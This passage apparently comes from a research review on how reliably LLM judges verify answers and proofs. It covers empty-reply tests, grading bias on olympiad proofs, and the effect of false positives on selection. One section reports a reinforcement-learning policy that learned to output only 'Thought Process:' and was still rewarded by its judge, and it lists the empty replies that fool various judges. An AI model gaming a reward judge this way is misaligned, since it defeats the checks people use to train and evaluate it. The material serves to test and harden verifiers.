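In the human study, 19 undergraduates who had passed a test in mathematics and reading judged answers to 40 MATH-500 problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from 152 judgements, so the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points and the explanations may have had no effect. LLM judges that had to answer immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% accuracy when they saw an explanation. But they reached 85.0% without one when they could reason briefly first, so the explanation helped about as much as brief reasoning did.

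Averages of this kind can hide what happens to wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues tested three LLM judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They looked at wrong answers that the judges had rejected when shown no explanation. After seeing the explanation, the judges accepted 16% of these answers from OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 73% of those from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger one.

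The judges could reason before their verdict only when there was no explanation, so some of these reversals may come from less careful judging. That can't explain the difference between the two generators, because it applies equally to both. The difference might still come from the questions, since DeepSeek-V3 failed on only about 33 of the 200.

The evidence on preference training is also mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu3.1-8B at different stages of training, looking at wrong GSM8K answers that judges had accepted when shown no explanation. When shown an explanation, the judges rejected 72% of these answers before preference training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that smoother writing had hidden the errors. But the model's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82%, so its remaining errors may have been harder to find regardless of the writing. On the corresponding MMLU answers,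 the judges rejected a slightly larger share after preference training.

Changing the style of a fixed answer separates these possibilities. Zhu and colleagues had Tulu3.1-8B rewrite explanations from three small models as numbered steps, in a formal style, or in simpler language, without changing the final answer. They measured the judges' accuracy by giving equal weight to right and wrong answers, and equal weight to cases the judges had got right and wrong without the explanation. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered accuracy for all three models' explanations, by 1.5 to 8.0 points. On MATH-500, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 3.0.

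Simplified explanations did the most harm on GSM8K. The model that simplified them was told to remove repetition and keep every step, but a model of this size may have cut details that the judges needed. Neat presentation didn't reliably help the judges find errors, and its effects were much smaller than the gap between OLMo2-7B and DeepSeek-V3. The content of the stronger model's explanations, or which questions it got wrong, therefore probably mattered more than their layout and tone.

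Hedging the less certain explanations didn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues ranked explanations by the generator's own confidence and rewrote the least confident share to express uncertainty. The best results usually came from hedging every explanation or none, and the gain was typically below 2 points. The generators' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong, so selective hedging gave the judge little useful information.

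## Testing with outputs that contain no answer

Testers can check a verifier for false positives by giving it replies that can't be correct, such as a blank space, a colon, or "Let's solve this problem step by step." with nothing after it. They pair the same reply with every question in a benchmark and count the acceptances. Every acceptance is a false positive, so the test needs no labels and no generator. This is simpler than editing solutions to test for style, which takes care and requires knowing which versions are still valid. With 5,000 questions, the margin of error is at most 1.4 percentage points.

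This test needs replies that are wrong for every question. *Judging the Judges* (2024) ran an early version using "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question. "Yes" is suitable only for benchmarks without yes-or-no questions, since it is the right answer to some of those. Llama-2 70B accepted many of these replies, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed fairly well with human verdicts.

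If a reward model has no natural threshold for accepting an output, the tester can count how often an empty reply scores higher than a correct answer to the same question.

### A policy that learned to write only an opening phrase

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and rewarded the policy if the two matched. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy moved far from the original model.

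Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else, and nearly all the rest with similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training was going well. Gupta and Joshi report other training runs in which policies collapsed to empty outputs.

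### Acceptance rates for ten judges

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten existing judges and two that they had retrained on examples of this kind. They used ten fixed replies. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from GSM8K (1,319 questions), MATH (5,000), AIME exams from 1983 to 2024 (933), and two general sets, Multi-subject RLVR (6,000) and NaturalReasoning (5,000).

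Seven of the ten models were general-purpose. They received the question, the reply and the reference answer, and had to answer only yes or no. Their instructions were to answer no if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so accepting an empty reply also violated those instructions. The other three, Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM, had been fine-tuned to compare answers with references and used their own prompts.

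| Judge | FPR, average | FPR, GSM8K | FPR, AIME | Highest FPR for one reply on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
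| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 9.4% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

A low average can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier accepted 9.7% of the empty replies overall, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87% of the AIME problems. The last column matters more than the average for a scorer that will supply rewards, because a policy in training can earn them with just one reply that the scorer accepts.

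How often a judge accepts empty replies also depends on the benchmark. o1 accepted far more of them on GSM8K than on AIME, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks could easily pick the wrong judge.

### Model size, the question and reasoning first

Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty replies when Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.10. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two Llama models had similarly high rates despite their difference in size.

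Zhao and colleagues suggest that the false positive rate rises for the largest judges because they solve the question themselves. Such a judge would then compare the reference answer with its own solution, find that they match, and accept the reply without checking it. The researchers sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this.

Leaving out the question partly tests this idea, because a judge can't solve a question it isn't given. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on empty replies fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and solving the question can't explain the false positives that remained.

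The prompt may also explain an apparent conflict between two papers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of replies containing only meaningless symbols such as "{". The prompt for that paper's untrained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter judges left out the question and told them to reject nonsense. If Qwen2.5-72B was given the same prompt, that could account for most of the difference between the papers. The acceptance rate in this test therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

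Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question only for mathematics. In other subjects, a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues tried this with four judges, taking the majority of five verdicts each time. The table compares the average false positive rates on the three mathematics sets for one-word verdicts and for reasoning with voting.

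| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted the most empty replies on GSM8K, the easiest set, and the fewest on AIME, the hardest. Within each family, the larger model also accepted more than the smaller one. Both patterns would fit if the judges were solving the questions themselves and comparing their own answers with the reference. A judge would then accept an empty reply only when its own answer was correct, which is more likely with easier questions and larger models.

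The same explanation works poorly for one-word verdicts. A judge that can write only "yes" or "no" cannot write out a solution to an AIME problem, yet Llama-3-70B accepted 89% of the empty replies to AIME problems under that restriction.

On the two general sets, reasoning and voting lowered the false positive rate for every judge except Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell most on Multi-subject RLVR, from 51.4% to 5.3%. Zhao and colleagues tested reasoning and voting only together, so the effect of each alone is unknown.

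### Why an empty reply can pass

Judges probably accept these outputs both because of distribution shift and because some of the outputs resemble careful work. A judge must have seen few answers in training that consisted of a single colon, and an opener like "Let's solve this problem step by step." usually precedes a full solution, often a correct one. This explanation is still conjecture, although the acceptance rates are well established.

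Comparing symbols with openers gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliarity and the look of reasoning each matter, because a comma is unfamiliar but doesn't look like reasoning. On average across the five benchmarks, GPT-4o accepted a lone comma 1.1% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 34.8% of the time. Llama-3-70B accepted the comma 85.9% of the time and the opener 69.4%. The look of reasoning therefore seems to matter a good deal for GPT-4o, while Llama-3-70B accepts unfamiliar replies with or without it. However, GPT-4o also accepted a blank space about 21% of the time, so the look of reasoning doesn't explain all of its false positives.

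GPT-4o seems to respond more to an opener's wording than to its meaning. On GSM8K, it accepted "Solution" for 40.1% of questions but the Spanish equivalent for only 1.9%.

A judge may also fill in the missing answer from the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* gives an example in which the correct answer to a sum was 0.3 and the reply was only "{". In its printed reasoning, the judge interpreted the reply as the set {0.3} and accepted it on the grounds that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. *Judging the Judges* had already suggested that a judge given an unrelated reply might grade the reference answer instead.

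Pairing empty replies with wrong reference answers would help distinguish between these explanations. A judge that solves the question itself should reject more often, because its answer no longer matches the reference, while one that copies the missing answer from the reference should accept as often as before.

Fine-tuning on ordinary answers can raise or lower the rate at which a verifier accepts empty ones. Multi-sub RM, a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 1.1% of the empty replies, while its teacher accepted 66.8%. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, fine-tuned to match GPT-4o's verdicts, accepted 29.5% of empty symbols, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning. Both comparisons involve a change of prompt, which may account for part of the difference. Still, they fit the idea that training on ordinary answers leaves the verdict on empty ones largely to chance.

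In the same test, two judges called xVerify, trained to give a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted 0.2% of empty symbols. *From Accuracy to Robustness* offers two explanations, that superficial features of a reply can steer written reasoning and that training on a right-or-wrong label teaches a model to ignore such features. The absence of written reasoning can't be enough on its own, because Llama-3-70B also gave one-word verdicts and accepted most empty replies.

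### What a high or low rate means

A scorer that often accepts outputs with no answer is unsuitable as a source of rewards, because the policy can learn to produce those outputs. Tests on ordinary answers can miss the problem. For example, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90), and it was right on 94.3% of VerifyBench, a public test of judges that compare answers with references. A program can reject blank replies before the judge sees them, but it won't catch replies that contain only an opening phrase.

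A low false positive rate on these outputs is much less informative than a high one. A scorer that rejects everything has a rate of zero, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest rate in its family while being nearly useless as a judge. A competent judge may also reject every reply that is only a colon and still accept a fluent solution with one false step, since rejecting an empty reply doesn't require finding a false step. Automated searches also find more replies that judges wrongly accept, so a judge that rejects everything on a fixed list may still accept other replies that contain no answer.

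### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues tested judges from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models are now available. Results for newer judges are scattered and mostly come from checks that researchers ran as part of other work.

The clearest failure is in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which used three judges to grade written competition proofs from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme. Some of the texts contained only the problem prompt, repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B gave these texts full marks on all five of its attempts and described one as "a complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof", while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them zero.

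Averaging Nemotron's five scores didn't help, because Nemotron made the same mistake every time. The researchers had checked the three judges' combined scores against human grades for 90 proofs and found a correlation of 0.80, but none of those proofs was empty. The false scores inflated the graded model's best result over several attempts, because they fell on problems it otherwise failed.

In pilot runs for the agent benchmark *OmniStepBench* (2026), the main judge sometimes gave credit to empty outputs and to runs in which the agent had done nothing substantial. The benchmark now uses fixed rules to flag such cases and sends them to a second judge from another model family.

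*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a much lower rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that compared final answers with a key. Its instructions were to reject placeholders and incomplete answers, but it accepted 3 of 100 empty answers, so its true rate is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. It accepted none of 176 wrong answers, such as a different option letter or a number that was off by one. The samples are small, but they suggest that a judge can accept an empty answer even when it rejects ordinary mismatches.

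The most recent judges did well on an easier check. In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 score first-aid advice from 0 to 5. They hid 45 control answers among the real ones, including some that sounded clear but were no help. All four judges scored every control within its permitted range. But the range for the unhelpful answers went up to 3, the score for advice that misses only one or two important steps, so a judge could have passed while rating useless advice as nearly complete.

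## Testing on written proofs

A judge has to follow the argument to grade a written proof, whereas it can reject an empty reply without doing so. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, because the problem already states the conclusion. A valid proof and an invalid one can therefore end with the same sentence. When a problem does have a final answer, a proof can still reach it through invalid reasoning. One false step can invalidate everything that depends on it, however many other steps are sound.

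A wrong proof can also look just like a right one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An early result is that a set can't contain both a number *d* and its negative, −*d*. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The false step reads like an ordinary reference to an earlier result, and a judge can find it only by comparing the two statements.

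### Proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as graders, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each test item, they picked a target grade at random and damaged the steps that earn the corresponding points in the marking scheme. Of the 71 errors they planted, 27 were logical gaps, 18 were misapplied theorems, and the rest were conceptual errors, calculation slips and incomplete justifications. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

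The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

Here *D* is the mean squared difference between the experts' grade and the model's grade for the same proof. The denominator is the mean squared difference expected after randomly shuffling the model's grades among the proofs. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling. Because the differences are squared, one disagreement of four points counts as much as 16 disagreements of one point.

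QWK also falls when a model grades everything too high. Suppose the two sets of grades have the same average and each has a standard deviation of 2. After shuffling, the mean squared difference would be 2² + 2² = 8. If the mean squared difference before shuffling is 2, QWK is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If the model then adds two points to every grade, ignoring the cap at 7, both differences rise by 4 and QWK drops to 1 − 6/12 = 0.50, although the model still ranks the proofs in the same order.

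The two experts agreed with a QWK of 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other for 85% of the proofs. Even with a reference solution and the marking scheme, no model reached 0.70, a minimum taken from guidance on automated scoring in schools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning came closest, reaching 0.69 when the researchers averaged 16 attempts. Without those materials, the highest QWK was 0.53, from GPT-5-mini.

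With only 48 proofs, the gap between the best model and the experts is uncertain. In the test where DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.69, its correlation with the experts was 0.72, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.83. The interval for QWK is probably about as wide. The weaker graders scored too far below 0.76 for this uncertainty to matter.

The table lists the graders that Ospanov and colleagues tested both with and without the materials. Bias is the model's average grade minus the experts'. All figures are averages over single attempts.

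| Grader | QWK, with materials | Bias, with materials | QWK, without | Bias, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | 0.04 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | +2.9 | 0.18 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no extended reasoning | 0.29 | +2.1 | 0.05 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no extended reasoning | 0.23 | +2.1 | 0.07 | −2.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | +1.9 | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | +1.9 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
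| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | +1.5 | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 | 0.37 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (two versions) | 0.45, 0.51 | +1.3, +1.2 | 0.35, 0.50 | −0.4, −0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 | 0.44 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | +0.5 | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 0.61 | +0.3 | 0.46 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, extended reasoning | 0.63 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −1.4 |

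With the materials, 18 of the 20 graders were too generous. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose bias was almost exactly zero. Without the materials, most graders were too strict.

Ospanov and colleagues think the marking scheme leads small models to award most of the points on each line. They made the proofs by damaging copies of the reference solution, which may add to this effect because a grader that looks for matches with the reference will still find many.

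Without materials, GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 graded the first set too strictly but were too lenient on a second set of 200 proofs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors. GPT-5's bias was +0.6 instead of −0.6, and Kimi-K2.5's was +0.9 instead of −1.0. Experts regraded 50 of the proofs in the second set and came close to the intended grades, so bad labels probably don't explain the reversal. The second set also includes problems from three other competitions, so the cause could be the problems or the kind of error.

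A grader with a bias near zero can still make large errors in both directions. Adding the bias to the average size of the error and halving the sum gives the points a grader wrongly awards per proof. Subtracting the bias from the average size of the error and halving the result gives the points it wrongly withholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors averaged 1.47 points in size, so it wrongly awarded about 0.72 points per proof and wrongly withheld about 0.75. GPT-5 wrongly awarded 1.23 points per proof and wrongly withheld 0.27.

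Repeating the grading didn't remove the bias. GPT-4o gave such similar grades each time that its majority grade over 16 attempts was still 3.1 points too high. Ospanov and colleagues did better by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then rate the arguments. Compared with a majority vote, this cut Kimi-K2.5's bias from +2.2 to +0.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's from +1.4 to +0.3. Qwen3.5-27B's bias, however, went from +1.8 to −1.0, meaning its grades became too low.

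### Proofs that models wrote themselves

Planted errors may differ from the errors a generator makes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) instead used 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had written for 145 competition problems. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers compared many grader setups. The best, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a reference solution and marking scheme and takes the median grade.

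ProofGrader's average bias was almost zero. Among proofs where two of the five runs had missed the experts' grade by at least two points, Ma and colleagues found too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. They inspected 50 such proofs by hand but don't say what total the percentages are based on. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 50, but 47 and 53 out of 435 would round to them.

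Only the cases where ProofGrader gave too much credit could become false positives. It sometimes treated a fatal error, such as a broken reduction to a simpler problem, as a minor lack of justification. It also gave credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme or built an elaborate framework, such as a custom transformation, around a false central claim. When it gave too little credit, it often penalised one flaw twice, required needless detail, or marked down a correct proof for an early misstep.

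Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six scored proofs too high, by 0.9 points for o3 and up to 2.6 for GPT-4o. The excess was largest on weak proofs. On proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points, o3 without these materials gave 1.7 points too many on average. Providing the materials reduced every model's bias.

In the USAMO test, by contrast, the materials made most graders more generous. For GPT-5, which was in both studies, the materials lowered the bias from +1.0 to +0.3 on the model-written proofs but raised it from −0.6 to +1.0 on the USAMO solutions with planted errors. The kind of proof probably explains much of this difference. Most model-written proofs earned few points, and a grader without a marking scheme has trouble judging how much progress they make. The altered USAMO solutions still follow the right approach,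 so a grader with the reference has less reason to doubt them.

ProofGrader's results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because it used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave it newly generated schemes instead, its accuracy fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own proofs 1.4 points too high and o3's about right, although the other two graders were also the most generous, or nearly the most generous, to Gemini's proofs.

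*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded weak proofs too leniently when it had no reference. The study used 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems and a larger collection of model-written solutions from MathArena, a public benchmark. The model gave too many points to solutions worth 0 to 4 and almost never awarded fewer than 3. On MathArena, its grade was within one point of the human grade for only 32% of solutions. Giving every solution the most common grade would have achieved 56%. Even so, the model separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well.

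### Why a grading error is not yet a false positive

A selector accepts or rejects, so a wrong grade matters only if it moves a proof across the threshold. For example, suppose ten invalid proofs each deserve 3 points and the selector accepts grades of 6 or more. A grader that gives every proof 5 has a bias of +2 and an FPR of zero. A grader that gives 7 to two of the proofs and 2 to the other eight has a bias of zero but an FPR of 20%.

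The grader that Mahdavi and colleagues tested roughly resembles the first of these. By contrast, GPT-4o's errors in the USAMO test were about as large as those of a grader that gives every proof full marks, and such a grader has an FPR of 100% at any threshold. For the models in between, the average bias doesn't determine the FPR. Ospanov and colleagues could calculate it from their existing grades by counting how many of the proofs that experts graded below 6 received 6 or more from the model.

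As with process reward models, a shared bias does less harm when the selector only has to rank candidates. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts graded them all. When ProofGrader chose one proof per problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, against 4.62 for the best possible choices. When o3 instead judged each proof only as correct or incorrect, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48, partly because these verdicts don't rank the accepted proofs.

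Graders in these studies are more often too generous than too strict, especially when the proof is weak or the grader is a weaker one. But there are enough exceptions that a tester shouldn't assume a new judge will be too generous. *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of lemmas from recent research papers, reports that its LLM judge often rejected proofs for imprecise wording that mathematicians would have considered insignificant.

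### Acceptance rates for wrong proofs

Fewer studies report an acceptance rate. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* tested GPT-5, with a high reasoning setting, on 48 proofs that another model, GPT-OSS, wrote for the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven, a false positive rate of 14.6%. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements eliminated false positives.

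The 95% interval is roughly 7% to 27%, and wider if errors on the same problem are correlated. GPT-5 judged about 85% of these proofs correctly, but every proof it accepted was wrong. If one proof in ten had been valid and GPT-5 had accepted 90% of the valid ones, about 59% of the accepted proofs would still have been wrong. The same paper reports that leading models reach more than 90% accuracy on an easier set of proofs, but this is weak evidence of how they perform when valid proofs are rare.

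Some LLM judges assume that the problem statement is true, which can lead them to reward a proof of a false claim or penalise a correct counterexample. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how LLMs grade university mathematics, includes an algebra problem whose statement is false. Experts gave the submitted "proofs" zero, noting that their writers hadn't realised the statement was wrong. The LLM judges also missed the error and gave the proofs credit. In an algorithms problem, one direction of an "if and only if" claim is false, and some solvers correctly gave a counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as a judge, took off a tenth of their marks on the grounds that the question probably expected a proof.

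*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a benchmark of proof quality, tried three smaller, cheaper models as judges of correctness, including GPT-OSS-120B. It rejected them after finding them either too inaccurate or clearly biased in favour of certain generators.

### Research papers with known errors

Competition proofs are shorter than research papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers, first posted between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later corrected a specific lemma, theorem or proposition. The authors' revision notes identify 109 errors. Some had little effect, and in one note the authors write that their main results are unchanged. In another note, the authors write that they no longer know whether their main result is true.

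GPT-5.4 mini read each paper and listed the errors it found. The researchers repeated this eight times and counted an error as found if any list gave its location. The model missed roughly 40% of the errors. They also tested a method in which the model rewrites the paper as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof, and then checks each module alone. This method found more errors than direct reading at every number of runs, but it also missed about 40% after eight.

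This 40% is the share of errors the model missed, not the share of papers it accepted. The model reported several errors per paper that matched no revision note, so rejecting every paper with a reported error would probably have rejected most of the papers. That rule might also have rejected most sound papers, but the benchmark can't test this because it contains no papers known to be sound. Some unmatched reports may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned. The scoring could also give the model too much credit, since naming the right lemma counted as success even if the model objected to the wrong thing in it.

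A smaller test by Barkallah and colleagues required the model to give the right reason for rejecting a proof. They took proofs from the second round of First Proof, a project in which AI systems try to solve problems from mathematicians' own research, and kept 16 on which expert referees had agreed on the verdict. Three were correct, and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5, with web search, found 54% of the errors in a single direct reading and 66% with the rewriting method. Repeated checking raised the rewriting method's figure to 71% but hardly changed the figure for direct reading.

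A judge can reject a flawed proof without finding every error in it. The 13 flawed proofs averaged nearly two errors each. If a judge had an independent 46% chance of missing each error, it would miss both errors in about 21% of proofs with two. The misses are probably not independent, since a judge that can't follow the subject may miss every error in a proof.

### Expert review of machine-approved proofs

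The Erdős study by Feng and colleagues is still the clearest count of what experts find among proofs that a verifier has approved. Of the 200 answers the experts could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 didn't answer the question Erdős had meant. Someone who needs that question answered would count all 187 (93.5%) as wrong.

A correct answer to the right question may not be new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes that the team classed 13 of the problems as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. A verifier that checks only the argument can't detect whether a solution is already known, so that takes a separate search.

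*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports how AI systems did on ten research problems and includes the referees' reports. Mathematicians refereed the solutions blind and rated each as essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

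Four systems submitted 39 solutions in all. If each could submit one per problem, they withheld at most one of 40 possible answers. Submitting a proof is a weak form of approval, and by that measure three or four of the best system's ten approvals were wrong. In the sample that Barkallah and colleagues used, 13 of 16 proofs were flawed, a much higher share. But they had excluded proofs on which the referees disagreed and all proofs from the system with the most errors, so their share doesn't describe the whole round.

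Expert review also has limits. The first round of First Proof had no formal grading, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check. Reviewers can't classify such a proof as a true or false positive, so any published false positive rate leaves it out.

### What a formal proof settles

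Writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean removes doubt about whether its steps are valid. Barkallah and colleagues say such proofs are easy to check because every step has exactly one meaning and each lemma states its premises and conclusion, so a program can check each lemma separately. In the IMO example, Lean would reject a proof that used "*S* doesn't contain both *d* and −*d*" as if it were "all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign", however convincing the text sounded.

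*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems a budget of $300 for each of 68 open Erdős problems. Every solution had to pass formal verification, so no expert had to referee the steps. The systems solved some of the problems autonomously.

The remaining doubt is about the formal statement itself. An answer to a misread question, like 50 of the answers in the Erdős study, could pass a formal check if the formal statement contained the same misreading. Sometimes the original question is itself unclear. The AI system Aristotle wrote a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. When work on it began, the wording on the problem website was vague, and nobody was sure which interpretation Erdős had intended. Lean could check a proof of any one interpretation, but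 people had to decide which interpretation to accept.

A precise statement can also miss the point of a problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with Lean statements, rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture for this reason. That version says that a logical theory has either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute, says that no size lies between those two. Anyone who assumes it can prove this version immediately, without learning anything about models.

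Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, because the reader needs to understand only the theorem and the definitions it uses. It still takes judgement, and a developer who gives the task to an LLM reintroduces a learned scorer that can produce false positives. Formal proof isn't yet practical for much current research. Barkallah and colleagues note that libraries of formal definitions are far from complete, and that formalising a research result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance.

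## Calculating what selection among many candidates does to the error

The false positive rate describes one wrong output at a time, but a selector usually has many candidates for the same question, and each wrong one is another chance for a false positive. If the scorer only accepts or rejects, its two error rates and the generator's solve rate are enough to calculate how often the selector picks a right answer. If the selector instead takes the highest-scoring candidate, how often it is right depends on which candidates get the very highest scores.

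### Accepting or rejecting each candidate

Let *p* be the probability that the generator solves a particular question in one try, *t* the TPR and *f* the FPR. The generator draws N candidates, and the selector submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If the scorer accepts none, the selector submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

A candidate is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*. The scorer accepts a candidate, right or wrong, with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). (In the earlier precision formula, *s* stood for the solve rate, which is *p* here.) The chance that it accepts at least one of *N* candidates is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ.

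It remains to find how often the submitted candidate is right. Iyengar does this by putting the candidates in random order and submitting the first that the scorer accepts, which amounts to picking an accepted one at random. That candidate is right with probability *a*/*s*, the precision, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

Suppose *p* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. Then *a* = 0.18, *s* = 0.42 and the precision is 43%.

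| Candidates | Coverage | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% | 57% | under 1% |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises coverage by 38 percentage points but success by only 5. Success cannot exceed *a*/*s* for any number of candidates. On a harder question with *p* = 0.01, the same scorer limits success to 2.9%, even though a few hundred draws would almost certainly include a right answer.

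With a single candidate, the selector does slightly worse than the generator alone (18% against 20%) because it sometimes rejects a right answer and has no other to submit. Iyengar found a larger loss with a verifier of software patches, where filtering one attempt per issue at a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Submitting a random candidate when the scorer accepts none would avoid this loss without changing the ceiling.

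Drawing more candidates can make up for false negatives but not for false positives, because the extra draws add right and wrong accepted answers in the same proportion as before. With *f* = 0 and *t* = 0.9, 16 candidates give 96% success. Halving *t* lowers that to 78%, but drawing 32 candidates brings it back to 95%. Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that false positives cap the success rate, while false negatives only slow its approach to 100%.

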